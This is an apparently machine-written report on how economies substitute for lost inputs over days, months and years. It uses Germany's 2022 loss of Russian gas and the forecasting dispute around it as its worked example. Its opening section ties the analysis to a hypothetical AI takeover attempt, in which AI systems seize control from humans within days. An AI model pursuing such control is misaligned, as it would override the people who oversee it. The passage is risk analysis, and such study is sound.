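# Short-run and long-run substitution: the 2022 European gas cutoff and what it implies for losing AI suddenly

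## What substitution is and why it takes time

In economics, substitution means using something else when a good or an input becomes scarce or expensive. A household short of heating gas plugs in an electric heater, and a chemical company that can no longer afford to make ammonia buys it from abroad. The harm from a sudden loss depends largely on how easily people can substitute. Economists have measured this for decades, especially for energy, and have mostly found that people replace much more of a lost input after several years than after several weeks.

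The finding bears on the resilience argument about AI, which holds that society would adapt to the loss or misbehaviour of AI systems, so depending on them does not make an AI takeover much easier. Its proponents point to how well economies have coped with other losses, such as Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022. But Germany had months to adapt, and a takeover attempt, in which AI systems try to seize control from humans against their will, might leave only days. The resilience argument may therefore assume more time than such an attempt would allow.

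### Two measures of response

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. If the price of petrol rises by 10 percent and drivers buy 2 percent less, the elasticity is −0.2. Economists call demand "inelastic" when the elasticity is between 0 and −1, which means that buyers cut back by a smaller percentage than the price rises and so spend more in total.

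The elasticity of substitution measures how far users shift from one input to others when their relative price changes. Suppose commuters can drive or take the train, and petrol becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to train tickets. If the ratio of petrol to train travel falls by about 10 percent, the elasticity is 1. If the ratio falls by only half a percent, the elasticity is 0.05. At zero, nobody shifts at any price because no replacement is possible. For example, a bicycle maker who runs short of wheels cannot make up for them with extra frames. In this case, called Leontief production after the economist Wassily Leontief, inputs are used in fixed proportions, so losing a fifth of one input means losing a fifth of output.

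For an input with a small share of total spending, the price elasticity and the elasticity of substitution are nearly equal in size. In the simplest case, with two inputs and output held constant, the price elasticity equals −(1 − a) times the elasticity of substitution, where a is the input's share of spending. At a share of 1 percent, the two differ in size by only 1 percent. The many published estimates of price elasticity can therefore serve as a rough guide to how replaceable such an input is.

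An elasticity also depends on how much of the economy it describes. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann 2023), a study of how Germany adjusted to losing Russian gas, stresses that substitution is easier for a whole economy than for any one production process. It cites Hendrik Houthakker's 1955 proof that firms that each work in strictly fixed proportions can add up to an economy whose elasticity of substitution is 1. The plants that use an input least efficiently shut down, the input goes to plants that get more out of it, and customers turn to other products. So even if nothing can replace gas in a particular furnace, the country may still be able to substitute away from gas. But this also takes time, because orders, deliveries and customers all have to move between firms.

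### How large a loss follows from a cut

A standard formula connects the loss of an input to the loss of output. It assumes that an economy combines one input, say gas, with everything else it uses, and that the elasticity of substitution between the two stays constant:

Y/Y0 = [a·g^((s−1)/s) + (1−a)]^(s/(s−1))

Here Y/Y0 is output after the cut as a fraction of output before it, a is the input's share of expenditure before the cut, g is the fraction of the input that is left, and s is the elasticity of substitution. The amounts of all other inputs stay the same.

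Moll and colleagues consider an input that makes up 1 percent of spending, roughly the share of gas in Germany, and a 20 percent cut in its supply. At s = 0, output falls by the full 20 percent, whatever the input's share, because a fifth of the workers and machines have nothing to work with. At s = 1, output falls by only 0.2 percent, which is the share multiplied by the cut.

The loss in the intermediate case is surprisingly small. At s = 0.05, which is very close to no substitution, output falls by 2.7 percent, almost nine tenths less than it would with no substitution at all. The exponent (s−1)/s is −19, and 0.8 to the power −19 is about 69. Multiplying that by the share of 0.01 gives 0.69, and adding 0.99 for the other inputs gives 1.68. Raising 1.68 to the power −1/19 gives 0.973, the fraction of the original output that remains.

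The input's share of spending matters once s is above zero. If that share is 2 percent instead of 1, Moll and colleagues put the loss at 4.5 percent.

Their illustration stops at a cut of 20 percent, and deeper cuts give very different results. The table extends the calculation, keeping the share at 1 percent. Apart from the 20 percent row, the figures are this report's own calculations, using the same formula.

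| Depth of the cut | Output lost at s = 0 | Output lost at s = 0.05 | Output lost at s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% | 2.3% |

At s = 0.05, increasing the cut from 20 to 50 percent multiplies the loss by thirteen. With a 90 percent cut, the economy does only slightly better than one with no substitution.

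The reason is in the two terms inside the brackets. The term for the other inputs stays at 0.99, while the term for the scarce input grows very quickly as the input runs out. It is 0.69 with 80 percent of the input left and over 5,000 with 50 percent left, at which point the other inputs barely affect the sum. The two terms are equal at a cut of about 21.5 percent. Well beyond that point, output is proportional to what remains of the input, at about 1.27 times the fraction left, so half the input supports 64 percent of output and a tenth supports 13 percent. A low but positive elasticity therefore does little against deep cuts but protects an economy against shallow ones, up to slightly more than the 20 percent in the well-known example.

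An elasticity of 0.05 is probably too low for a whole economy with a year to adjust. In the formula, a 20 percent cut at that elasticity raises the input's share of spending from 1 percent to about 41 percent, and Moll and colleagues regard even a rise to 20 percent as unreasonable for gas. But for the first few days of a shortage, 0.05 may be too high.

Also, s may change as the cut deepens. People give up the least valuable uses first, which makes each further reduction harder. But a very high price may bring in an alternative that nobody would have paid for before, which makes further reductions easier. We can't tell from the formula which effect is larger, and estimates based on modest price changes are a poor guide to a loss of nine tenths.

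### Why the response grows with time

The Le Chatelier principle is the tendency of responses to grow as more things become free to adjust. Paul Samuelson brought it into economics in 1947 and named it after the chemist Henry Le Chatelier, who had described how a chemical system in balance reacts to a disturbance. In Samuelson's version, when buyers have fully adapted to a price and it then changes slightly, their response is at least as large if everything is free to change as it is if some things are fixed.

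Suppose two identical factories make their output in the cheapest way at today's gas price, but only one can change its furnaces if the price moves. At today's price their costs are equal. At any other price the flexible factory's costs are equal or lower, because it can always leave its furnaces alone. If each factory's cost is plotted against the price of gas, the slope of the curve is the amount of gas the factory uses, since a one-cent rise in the price adds one cent for every unit it burns. The flexible factory's curve touches the other at today's price and runs below it on both sides, so it must bend more sharply. Its slope therefore falls faster as gas gets more expensive, which means the flexible factory cuts its gas use by more.

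This argument covers only small changes. *The LeChatelier Principle* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1996) extended the result to large ones, relying on feedback between what adjusts quickly and what adjusts slowly. When gas becomes expensive, the factory burns less of it, which makes a gas furnace less worth keeping. Once the factory has replaced the furnace, it burns even less gas.

Equipment is the most familiar example of something that is fixed in the short run. Economists compare it to putty that hardens into clay. Before a company builds a plant, it can choose machines that use much energy or little. Once the plant is built, its energy needs are set, and energy use falls only as fast as owners replace or rebuild the machines. Kehoe and Atkeson (1995), in *Putty-Clay Capital and Energy*, use this model to explain why energy use adjusts slowly after a price change. The model also fits two facts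 that otherwise seem contradictory. Energy use within a country hardly changes in the years after a price rise, yet countries where energy has long been expensive use much less of it.

Contracts and skills also slow substitution. A buyer who has promised to take deliveries until the end of the year has little reason to look for another supplier before then. A firm that has let its staff forget how to do a job by hand cannot get the skill back immediately by offering to pay for it. The commuter facing expensive petrol can drive more slowly tomorrow and share a car next week, but needs a year or two to change cars and perhaps longer to move house.

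Dekel, Quah and Sinander (2025), in *Comparative Statics with Adjustment Costs and the Le Chatelier Principle*, show that the principle holds under weak assumptions. Earlier versions assumed that, in the short run, some things could not change and others could change at no cost. Dekel and colleagues require only that a smaller adjustment never cost more than a larger one in the same direction, and that different adjustments reinforce one another. Under slightly stronger assumptions, the response to a lasting shock also grows steadily from one period to the next. They also find that decision-makers who consider only the present move in the same direction as those who plan ahead, but may do so more slowly.

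The principle can fail when price changes are large. Suen, Tseng and Silberberg (2000), in *The LeChatelier principle*, show that it then requires the input in question and the input that is fixed in the short run to remain substitutes, or remain complements, throughout the change. A machine that replaces workers in a small workshop may call for more of them in a large one. Across such a switch the feedback can reverse, so that adjusting the fixed input reduces the initial response instead of adding to it.

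Adjustment in large steps causes a different failure, which Dekel and colleagues illustrate with a numerical example. A person wants to move from 0 to 2, but in the short run can only stay at 0 or jump to 3 or beyond. They jump to 3 because it is nearer to 2 than 0 is. In the long run, when every step is possible, they settle at 2, so the short-run response is larger than the long-run one. A hospital that needs two generators but can only rent a set of three would be in this position.

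For AI, these exceptions matter less than a limit that applies even where the principle holds. The principle implies that the early response is smaller than the late one, but not how long the larger response takes. Dekel and colleagues note that the speed of adjustment depends on how costs rise with the size of each step, which their theorem does not specify. Only evidence about a particular input can show whether the long run arrives after six months or ten years.

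### What the estimates for energy look like

The evidence is richest for energy. *A meta-analysis on the price elasticity of energy demand* (Labandeira, Labeaga and López-Otero, 2016) pooled 951 short-run and 991 long-run estimates from 416 papers written between 1990 and 2014. The average elasticity for all energy was −0.22 in the short run and −0.65 in the long run, so a 10 percent price rise would reduce energy use by about 2 percent at first and 6 or 7 percent eventually. For natural gas the figures were −0.22 and −0.85, the widest gap of any fuel in the study.

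Newer work suggests that these averages are too high. Researchers are less likely to publish results that show no response to prices or have the wrong sign, so the published average exaggerates the response. *The Price Elasticity of Heating and Cooling Energy Demand* (Gechert, Mey and colleagues, 2025) collects almost 5,000 estimates for energy used in buildings and finds strong signs of this bias. After correcting for it, the study puts the short-run elasticity between −0.05 and −0.2 and the long-run elasticity between −0.1 and −0.3.

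For electricity, *Price Elasticity of Electricity Revisited* (Sikl, Irsova and colleagues, 2025) reports average elasticities of −0.231 in the short run and −0.532 in the long run, which shrink to −0.116 and −0.303 after correction for the bias. An older meta-analysis of petrol demand, summarised by Labandeira and colleagues, also corrected for the bias and found −0.09 and −0.31. The corrected estimates for the two fuels agree fairly well, at about −0.1 in the short run and −0.3 in the long run. The correction roughly halves the estimated response, but the response still grows over time.

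That growth makes a large difference in the formula, as rough elasticities of substitution of 0.12 for the short run and 0.30 for the long run show. With a share of 1 percent and the same arithmetic as in the table, losing half of the input reduces output by 12 percent in the short run and less than 2 percent in the long run. Losing 90 percent reduces output by 81 percent in the short run and 39 percent in the long run. Time to adjust therefore removes most of the loss from the first cut but only about half of the loss from the second. If the older, uncorrected long-run average of 0.65 were right, a 90 percent cut would reduce output by no more than 4 or 5 percent, so the estimated damage from deep cuts depends heavily on how the dispute over publication bias is resolved.

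These estimates come mostly from ordinary times, when anyone willing to pay could buy energy, and responses in a crisis can differ. *The price elasticity of natural gas demand of small consumers in Germany*, which uses data from 2018 to 2023, estimates small gas users' price elasticity at −0.04 for retail prices and −0.01 for wholesale prices. Both responses are well below the usual short-run averages, and the study concludes that only extreme price changes would move demand quickly. But the low figures need not mean that households did little, because the study estimates the effect of public awareness of the crisis separately. People may save gas because the news alarms them or the government asks them to, and a price elasticity does not capture this.

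### Days, months and years

The terms "short run" and "long run" hide a distinction that matters for sudden losses. Three horizons are worth keeping apart.

Over the immediate horizon, which runs from days to weeks, people can draw on stocks, reroute deliveries already on their way, or do without. Hardly anyone can install anything new in that time, and most of what looks like adaptation is people using less.

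In the short run, which lasts from a few months to about a year, people can use existing equipment differently but mostly cannot replace it. The German environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2025), lists such measures from the winters of high gas prices: lowering room temperatures, heating only some rooms, insulating pipes, and rebalancing hot water between radiators. None requires a new boiler. Industry can make some comparable changes. Moll and colleagues say that switching a glass-melting furnace from gas to fuel oil is probably impossible overnight but may well be feasible given enough time, and they record a case in which it happened.

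In the long run, after several years or more, equipment, skills, suppliers and technology can all change. The glassmaker can build an electric furnace, and the household can insulate its walls and buy a heat pump.

Economists often leave out the immediate horizon. They frequently use "short run" to mean a year, or whatever interval their data cover. *What if?*, the study by Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues that opened the German debate, forecast the "short run" cost of losing Russian energy, and Moll and colleagues later described the forecast as one for the first year. A VoxEU column about the same cutoff called it implausible to assume an elasticity of zero even in the short run. That is persuasive for a year, in which a whole economy can find many small savings, but much less persuasive for the first week. The column also calls the time frame crucial to the size of the loss. A reader who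 takes "short" literally could easily apply a result about twelve months to a disruption that lasts ten days.

### Buffers and new supply

An economy can also get through a shortage without substitution. A buffer, such as a stock or spare capacity, covers the shortfall for a limited time. New supply replaces the lost input with more of the same from another seller. Either can keep output steady while users change nothing about how they work, so someone who looks only at output may overestimate how flexible the economy is. Moll and colleagues avoid this mistake in their account of German gas by listing extra imports, lower consumption and changes in storage separately.

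In the formula, buffers and new supply raise g, the fraction of the input that users still have, while substitution works through s. If a country loses 40 percent of its gas and replaces half of that from elsewhere, its supply falls by 20 percent, and at s = 0.05 it loses 2.7 percent of its output. Without the new supply, it would lose about 24 percent of its output. New supply is valuable because it makes the cut small enough that even weak substitution can keep the loss of output small.

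A buffer also gives substitution time to become easier, though a deeper cut leaves less time. Suppose a country holds a stock equal to 30 days of normal use, and nobody reduces consumption. If it loses 20 percent of its supply, the stock lasts 150 days, long enough to reach the short run and make some of the changes possible then. If it loses 90 percent, the same stock lasts 33 days. A deep cut therefore reduces the protection each unit of elasticity provides and exhausts the stock before elasticity has had time to grow.

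Buyers can find new supply only if another seller has some to spare, there is a way to deliver it, and the event that stopped the first seller has not stopped the others. Pipeline gas is more often impossible to deliver to a new buyer than liquefied natural gas (LNG), which travels by ship and can be redirected at sea.

Some cases fall between substitution and new supply. When a German company stops making ammonia from gas and imports the ammonia instead, Moll and colleagues count this as substitution, because the company has replaced one input with another. For the country it resembles new supply, because a foreign producer is using the gas instead. Importing works as long as foreign producers still have gas.

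## The 2022 dispute over what losing Russian gas would cost Germany

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germans argued about what would happen if Europe banned Russian gas or Russia cut it off. Economists' estimates of the lost output ranged from a few tenths of a percent to more than 12 percent. The estimates differed mainly because economists disagreed about how much gas firms could replace within a year, which users would go without it, and how far the damage would spread.

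### Germany's position in March 2022

Russia supplied about 55 percent of Germany's gas and 30 percent of all the energy the country used. Bachmann and colleagues expected Germany to replace Russian oil and coal without much trouble, since other countries could ship both. Gas was harder to replace because it came by pipeline and Germany had no import terminals for liquefied natural gas (LNG). Terminals in neighbouring countries had limited capacity. The International Energy Agency thought the EU could realistically find another 30 billion cubic metres, 10 billion by pipeline and 20 billion as LNG, compared with the 155 billion it had bought from Russia in 2021.

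Industry used 36 percent of Germany's gas, households 31 percent, and trade and commerce 13 percent. Most of the rest went to power stations. The chemical industry used about a third of industry's share, some of it as a raw material that another fuel can't replace.

### The "What if?" estimate

Rüdiger Bachmann and eight co-authors wrote "What if?" in ten days and published it on 7 March, less than two weeks after the invasion.

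They first estimated how much gas Germany would lack over the following year. Assuming that new supplies could cover only 5 percent of its consumption, the shortfall was 50 percent. Power stations could save almost 20 percent of national consumption by burning coal instead. Households, services and industry would have to do without the remaining 30 percent.

Bachmann and colleagues estimated the cost with a model that one of them, David Baqaee, had developed with the economist Emmanuel Farhi. It covers 40 countries, plus a composite for the rest of the world, and divides production into 30 sectors. Trade tables show how much each sector buys from every other sector, at home and abroad. A shortage of gas can therefore spread to chemicals and then to whatever uses chemicals, but at each stage buyers can switch to other products or to foreign suppliers.

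How readily they do so depends on several elasticities. The two that matter most here govern substitution between the goods a sector buys and its own labour and capital, and substitution among goods from different sectors. Across three versions, the team set the first elasticity at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05, and the second at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.05. They then simulated an EU ban on all imports from Russia, with workers and machines unable to move between sectors. Germany's loss was 0.19 percent in the first version and 0.26 percent in the last.

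These are losses of gross national expenditure, the total spending of a country's households, government and investors. The team preferred this measure to GDP because GDP can miss the harm to consumers when an import becomes more expensive.

They also used the simple formula from the previous section, because elasticities are hard to measure for such large changes. For a 30 percent cut and an elasticity of 0.1, they estimated that national expenditure would fall by 2.3 percent and GDP by 2.2 percent, or up to €1,000 per person. Their published range for the loss of GDP was 0.5 to 3 percent. Moll and colleagues later explained that the team had rounded 2.3 up to 3 as a safety margin for effects outside the model.

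The team based its choice of 0.1 on studies of how gas users respond to prices. The version of the Labandeira meta-analysis that it used put the short-run price elasticity of gas at −0.18. Maximilian Auffhammer and Edward Rubin studied 300 million household gas bills and found −0.17 to −0.2. Jevgenijs Steinbuks found −0.16 for British manufacturers, and more than three times as much for the gas they burned for heat. The team went below all of these estimates to be cautious, but after the correction for publication bias described above, 0.1 looks like a mid-range value.

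This matters because the result is very sensitive to the elasticity: at 0.05, as in the earlier table, the loss is 11 percent.

The result is also sensitive to the size of the cut, which the team may have understated. The shortfall would have equaled 30 percent of national gas consumption, but the users who absorbed it accounted for only about 80 percent of that consumption, so their supply would have dropped by 37 or 38 percent. A cut that large raises the economic loss to about 5 percent at an elasticity of 0.1, but the loss stays below 2 percent at 0.18. The low estimate therefore depended on showing that the elasticity could not be much below 0.1.

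### Judging substitution by what people spend

Bachmann and colleagues approached this problem through spending on gas. If users can easily replace gas, a shortage raises its price only a little. If they cannot, they bid against one another and gas takes up a much larger share of national spending. The change in that share therefore shows how hard substitution is, wherever in the supply chain the difficulty lies. The team derived an approximate formula from this idea:

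Δlog W ≈ b × Δlog m + ½ × Δb × Δlog m

Here W is national expenditure, m is the quantity of gas imported, b is the share of national expenditure spent on gas imports before the cut, and Δ stands for a change.

Moll and colleagues consider a case where imports fall by 30 percent and the share rises from 1.2 to 4.8 percent. The logarithm of 0.7 is −0.357. The first term is 1.2 percent times −0.357, or −0.43 percent. The second is half the 3.6-percentage-point rise in the share times −0.357, or −0.64 percent. Together they give a loss of about 1 percent.

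The first term multiplies the cut by gas's original share of spending. This understates the loss, because each further unit of gas that users lose is worth more to them. The second term corrects for this. The two terms add up to the cut multiplied by the average of the old and new shares, which is 3 percent here.

The formula holds approximately in the full model with its 40 countries and 30 sectors, so a forecaster can estimate the loss without tracing every supply chain, but must guess how far spending on gas will rise. Nobody knew this in March 2022, so the team tried an extreme case in which Germany lost 30 percent of all its imported fossil energy and the share of spending on those imports tripled from 2.5 to 7.5 percent. The estimated loss in that case was 1.5 percent.

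The same reasoning limits how large the loss could plausibly be. For a 30 percent cut in gas to cost 12 percent of national expenditure, spending on gas would have to reach about two thirds of the total. In the simpler formula, gas's share of spending rises from 1 to 20 percent with an elasticity of 0.1, the level that Moll and colleagues consider unreasonable, and to 90 percent with an elasticity of 0.05. With no substitution, all spending goes to gas and wages fall to zero, which Bachmann and colleagues called nonsensical.

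This is a strong argument against very low elasticities as long as gas goes to whoever pays most for it. It is weaker if the government rations gas, because a factory it cuts off may lose far more than the gas would have cost, and that loss doesn't show up in spending on gas.

### Why a country can adapt when a plant cannot

Many managers said their plants could not run without gas. Moll and colleagues call this the "engineering view" of substitution. Houthakker's proof implies that the German economy as a whole may have been able to substitute for gas even if the managers were right about their own plants.

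Suppose five factories each make 20 units of output and none can change the amount of gas it needs per unit. They use 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 units of gas, 100 in total. If the gas supply falls by 20 units and every factory loses a fifth of its gas, total output falls by 20 percent. If gas becomes expensive instead, the factory that uses the most gas cuts back first. Halving its production saves the 20 units and lowers total output by only 10 percent. Its customers may be little affected if they can import the missing goods.

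The fear was that shortages would cascade from gas-using industries to their customers. Less gas would mean less glass, then fewer bottles, less medicine, and eventually worse hospital care. If nobody along the chain could find a replacement, the full cut would pass through every stage.

A replacement at any one stage of production is enough to keep the later stages running. A drug company can buy foreign bottles even if German glassmakers have no alternative to gas. Matthias Mertens and Steffen Müller found that 300 products accounted for about 90 percent of German industry's gas use, and argued that imports could replace many of them because they are widely traded. Manufacturing also makes up only about a quarter of German value added, so most of the economy would not face a direct gas shortage even in a severe industrial slump.

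### The case for a much larger loss

Tom Krebs, an economist at the University of Mannheim, made the opposing case in *Economic Consequences of a Sudden Stop of Energy Imports* (2022). He considered an embargo that began in May 2022 and lasted at least a year. Germany had used 912 terawatt-hours (TWh) of gas in 2021, including 430 TWh from Russia. Krebs assumed that it could replace 140 TWh of the Russian gas, leaving a gap of 290 TWh, or 32 percent of consumption. This was well below the 50 percent gap in "What if?", so his higher cost estimate did not come from a larger national shortage.

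The dispute was partly about which users would lose gas. German law gives households priority in a gas emergency. Krebs assumed that power stations and other energy companies could save 105 TWh and buildings 55 TWh. The savings in buildings already required almost every household to lower its heating by 1 or 1.5 degrees. Industry would have to give up the remaining 130 TWh, or 53 percent of its gas.

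Krebs then estimated that production worth about 5 percent of GDP depended on gas, mainly in chemicals, metals, glass, food, paper and engineering. He assumed a fifth of this production could switch to another fuel within the year, which was more than some industry surveys suggested. The rest, worth 4 percent of GDP, would lose 41 percent of its gas. With fixed proportions, it would also lose 41 percent of its output, or 1.6 percent of GDP.

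Krebs multiplied this direct loss by between 2 and 5 to allow for cascading effects, giving a loss of 3.2 to 8 percent of GDP. He added another 2 to 4 percent for weaker spending by households and firms, bringing the range to 5.2 to 12 percent. In a milder scenario, Germany found another 50 TWh of imports and industry lost only 33 percent of its gas. The loss was then 1.2 to 3 percent before counting weaker spending, close to the range in "What if?".

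Krebs knew Houthakker's result but doubted that it would apply in an emergency. He expected the Federal Network Agency, the German energy regulator, to decide which companies received gas. Even if the agency auctioned the gas, market power and a shortage of credit could keep it from its best uses. He therefore assumed that gas would reach plants at random. In the example of the five factories, random allocation gives an expected loss of 20 percent instead of 10. So how much Germany could substitute depended partly on how it distributed its remaining gas.

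The multiplier has weaker support. The upper value of 5 comes from research on the 2011 earthquake in Japan, but Krebs reports another calculation from the same research that gives only 2.2. He also cites American estimates of 6.6 to 15.6, and acknowledges that multipliers depend on the structure of each economy. With the same direct loss, raising the multiplier from 2 to 5 turns an ordinary recession into one of the worst since the Second World War.

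His best example of a cascade is the shortage of computer chips in 2021. The German car industry lost output worth more than 1 percent of GDP, although the missing chips themselves were worth very little. Losing an input that makes up a small share of spending can therefore cause a large loss. But the chip shortage is a better guide to losing a specialised part than to losing a bulk chemical, because carmakers often need one particular chip, while a chemical company can use ammonia from almost any producer.

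Krebs also criticised "What if?" directly, objecting that it lets everyone buy as much gas as they want at the market price and so leaves out a physical shortage. This is only partly right. "What if?" leaves out rationing, but its gas calculation does fix the amount of gas and let the price rise until demand matches it. Krebs also objected that it applies the same elasticities to all sectors, though gas-intensive plants may have far fewer alternatives than the rest of industry. An average elasticity can hide such bottlenecks if the plants' products are also hard to import.

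### The other forecasts

The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, estimated in April that GDP would fall by 5.1 percent. It estimated a direct loss of 1.5 percent of GDP, which cascading effects roughly doubled, and a further loss of 2 percent in 2022 from weaker demand. According to Krebs, the Bundesbank's scenario was close to his main scenario. In June the Bundesbank put the combined loss for 2023 at about 7 percent.

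Five economic research institutes that publish a joint forecast estimated a loss of 5.3 percent for 2023. They assumed a much smaller shortage, limited to the first four months of that year, and included weaker demand. They later calculated a loss of 9.9 percent for a severe shortage, counting only manufacturing.

Prognos, a consultancy working for a business association, produced the highest figure, 12.7 percent. It assumed a somewhat worse industrial shortage than Krebs, found a direct loss of 3.2 percent of GDP and multiplied it by four. The figure covers only the second half of 2022, so it is not directly comparable with the annual estimates.

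Sources disagree about the estimate from the IMK, an economic institute funded largely by trade unions. Moll and colleagues put it at 6 percent. Krebs lists 2.4 percent, which covers only the effect of higher prices on demand and assumes no physical shortage.

| Forecast | Loss | Depth of the cut | Substitution | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachmann and colleagues, full model | 0.2–0.3% | All EU imports from Russia | Main elasticities between 0.05 and 0.5 | One year |
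| Bachmann and colleagues, gas only | 2.2% | 30% of gas | Elasticity of 0.1 | One year |
| Krebs, main scenario | 3.2–8%, or 5.2–12% with weaker demand | 32% of gas, 53% of industry's | A fifth of industrial gas use can switch fuel | May 2022 to April 2023 |
| Krebs, milder scenario | 1.2–3%, or 3.2–7% with weaker demand | 27% of gas, 33% of industry's | As in the main scenario | May 2022 to April 2023 |
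| Bundesbank, April | 5.1% | Close to Krebs's main scenario | Similar method to Krebs | 2022 |
| Five institutes | 5.3% | Under 10% of annual gas use | A tenth of industrial gas use can switch fuel | 2023 |
| Prognos | 12.7% | Somewhat worse for industry than Krebs's main scenario | Similar method to Krebs | July to December 2022 |
| IMK | 2.4% or 6% | No physical shortage in the 2.4% figure | The 2.4% figure covers only demand | One year |

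Business leaders gave few numbers but predicted worse damage. Martin Brudermüller, the head of BASF, the world's largest chemical company, said on 31 March that losing Russian gas could cause Germany's "worst crisis since the end of World War II". Michael Hüther, who runs an industry-funded institute, warned of 2.5 to 3 million more unemployed. Such warnings assumed that industry had no alternative to gas in the short run and that shutdowns would spread to its customers.

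BASF did have a specific reason for concern. It said its main site in Ludwigshafen could keep running on half its usual gas but not on less. In Krebs's main scenario, industry as a whole would have received 47 percent of its usual gas, just under that level.

Chancellor Olaf Scholz sided with business. On a television talk show on 27 March, he called it "honestly irresponsible to calculate around with some mathematical models" that did not really work. He added that everyone he knew in business was certain that whole branches of industry would shut down. He had a point, since no model had been tested on such a cutoff. But the prediction of shutdowns also depended on the untested assumption that these industries and their customers could find no replacements.

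Most academic economists expected a smaller loss. In an April survey by Britain's Centre for Macroeconomics, 69 percent of the European economists who answered thought an immediate EU ban on Russian gas would reduce German growth by 1 to 3 percentage points a year. Only 4 percent expected a reduction of more than 5 points. However, they answered on the assumption that the government would offset the costs with well-targeted spending, so the survey did not measure how large a loss they expected without that spending.

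Three studies from the International Monetary Fund also put the loss at no more than 3 percent of GDP. They appeared in July, when Russia had already reduced its deliveries and Germany's gas storage was about 60 percent full. By then, Krebs considered his main scenario less likely than it had been in April.

### Falling demand and idle workers

The clearest gap in "What if?" was its treatment of weaker demand. When energy becomes expensive, households have less to spend on other things. Shops and factories then sell less and cut jobs or hours, and their workers spend less in turn. "What if?" included the initial loss of purchasing power but left out the resulting falls in production and employment, on the assumption that governments and central banks would prevent them.

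James Hamilton, an economist known for his work on oil shocks, pressed this point in a comment published with the retrospective by Moll and colleagues. The simple formula changes the amount of gas but keeps labour and capital fully in use. Hamilton sees a recession as a time when much labour and capital is idle, so the formula rules one out by assumption. He argued that much of the damage in past oil shocks came from people buying fewer cars, which left car workers and factories with too little to do.

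He also rejected the paper's proposed remedy of stimulating spending. Europe already had high inflation in 2022, so governments and central banks had little room to do this. In his view, stimulus would not have solved the problem anyway, because a factory built to make large cars cannot quickly switch to making whatever people want to buy instead.

Moll and colleagues accepted much of this criticism. They called the omission probably the biggest gap in the original analysis and said they had lacked the time to fill it, but they argued that filling it changed the answer only a little. Christian Bayer, one of the original authors, worked with two other economists to apply the same gas shock to a model in which prices adjust slowly and many households spend most of any change in their income. The loss stayed below 3 percent of GDP. Valerio Pieroni used a model of the same type and found losses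 of up to 3.4 percent, slightly above the original range.

These results answer Hamilton's objection better than they answer Krebs's. They add weaker demand to the original shock, but do not cover whether particular chemical or glass plants could replace gas, or who would receive gas under rationing. They also suggest that weaker demand adds roughly one percentage point to the loss, less than the 2 to 4 points Krebs took from other forecasts.

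Hamilton nevertheless thought the original forecast had proved largely correct. He suggested that gas had caused less trouble than oil because households can turn down the heating when gas is expensive, which takes no sales away from other businesses. When petrol is expensive, drivers mostly pay for it and buy less of something else.

### Who paid for the forecasts

Moll and colleagues argue that funding influenced the high estimates. The German trade union federation paid for Krebs's study and largely finances the IMK, and a business association paid for the Prognos study. They accuse the funders of commissioning forecasts with extreme assumptions to make every estimate look unreliable. They also note that companies that had built their business on cheap Russian gas had a reason to exaggerate how much Germany needed it.

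BASF's statements lend this some support. In late April, a month after Brudermüller's warning, the company told investors that it was preparing to replace gas where it could and could halve its gas use without stopping production. Tarek Hassan, another economist who commented on the retrospective, contrasted this calm account with the earlier interview. Still, both statements could be true, because a full cutoff might have left BASF with less than half its usual gas.

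The charge does less to explain the forecasts themselves. Krebs defended his results by pointing to similar ones from the Bundesbank and the five institutes, which used much the same method but had not been commissioned by unions or a business association. Two of the economists who wrote "What if?" worked at one of the five, the ifo Institute. Forecasters could evidently reach a loss of 5 percent or more without a union or business association as a client. Interest groups did pay for the studies with the two highest figures, of 12 percent and above, but those figures also depended on large multipliers and severe shortages, assumed in the studies, that anyone could examine. Moll and colleagues are also parties to the dispute, since two of the three helped write the low forecast.

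### How the fear of a cutoff affected policy

The wide range of estimates made it easy for the government to disregard them all. In early May, Jörg Kukies, the chancellor's chief economic adviser, said that nobody could ever determine whether the effect would be 2 percent or 10 percent of GDP, and that the government was therefore taking a pragmatic middle course. In practice, Germany kept buying Russian gas. It planned to give up Russian coal and oil by the end of 2022, but gas only by the end of 2024.

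According to Moll and colleagues, ministers relied mainly on executives from the industries that used the most gas, and rejecting the advice of both companies and unions would have been politically risky. They write that fear of a Russian cutoff was part of why Germany appeared hesitant about other sanctions and about supporting Ukraine. They leave it to historians to decide how far the warnings delayed weapons deliveries.

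Germany had other reasons for caution. Almost half of the gas it bought from Russia went on to other European countries, as Krebs points out, and several of them opposed an embargo. But the belief that Germany could not replace Russian gas gave Russia influence over German decisions while the gas was flowing. Germany kept buying partly to avoid a sudden cutoff, but Russia began one anyway in June.

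## How Germany replaced Russian gas in 2022 and 2023

Russia cut deliveries through Nord Stream 1, its main pipeline to Germany, to 40 percent of capacity in June 2022 and about 20 percent in July. It stopped them on 31 August, and explosions destroyed the pipeline four weeks later. Germany got through the following winter without gas rationing or a deep recession. It bought more gas from other countries and used about a fifth less than before. Much of the cost fell on workers' real wages, a few gas-intensive industries and people abroad, so Germany's first-year GDP does not measure the full cost.

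### The gas balance

Moll and colleagues compared Germany's gas supply and use from July 2022 to March 2023 with the same nine months in 2019 to 2021. They express each change as a percentage of consumption in the earlier period. Germany lost 41 percent from Russia, gained 33 percent from other countries, and used 20 percent less. An additional 10 percent went into storage, partly because the Russian gas company Gazprom had kept its German storage sites nearly empty. The changes in supply and in use, including storage, differ by about two percentage points.

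The 41 percent is lower than the 55 percent quoted in the spring debate. The 55 percent figure compares Russian imports with a full year's consumption, while these nine months include the whole winter, when Germany uses the most gas. Russia had also begun to deliver less before the summer of 2022, which makes the later drop look smaller.

The extra imports reduced the loss of gas from 41 percent to 20 percent. In the simple formula from the first section, with gas at 1 percent of spending and the elasticity of 0.1 used in "What if?", a 41 percent cut reduces output by 8 percent, while a 20 percent cut reduces it by only 0.7 percent. The elasticity might have been different for a deeper cut, but by this estimate new supply prevented most of the damage that substitution alone would have left. Germany's experience is therefore weaker evidence about substitution than it first appears, because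 substitution had to make up for only about half of the original loss.

### Where the replacement gas came from

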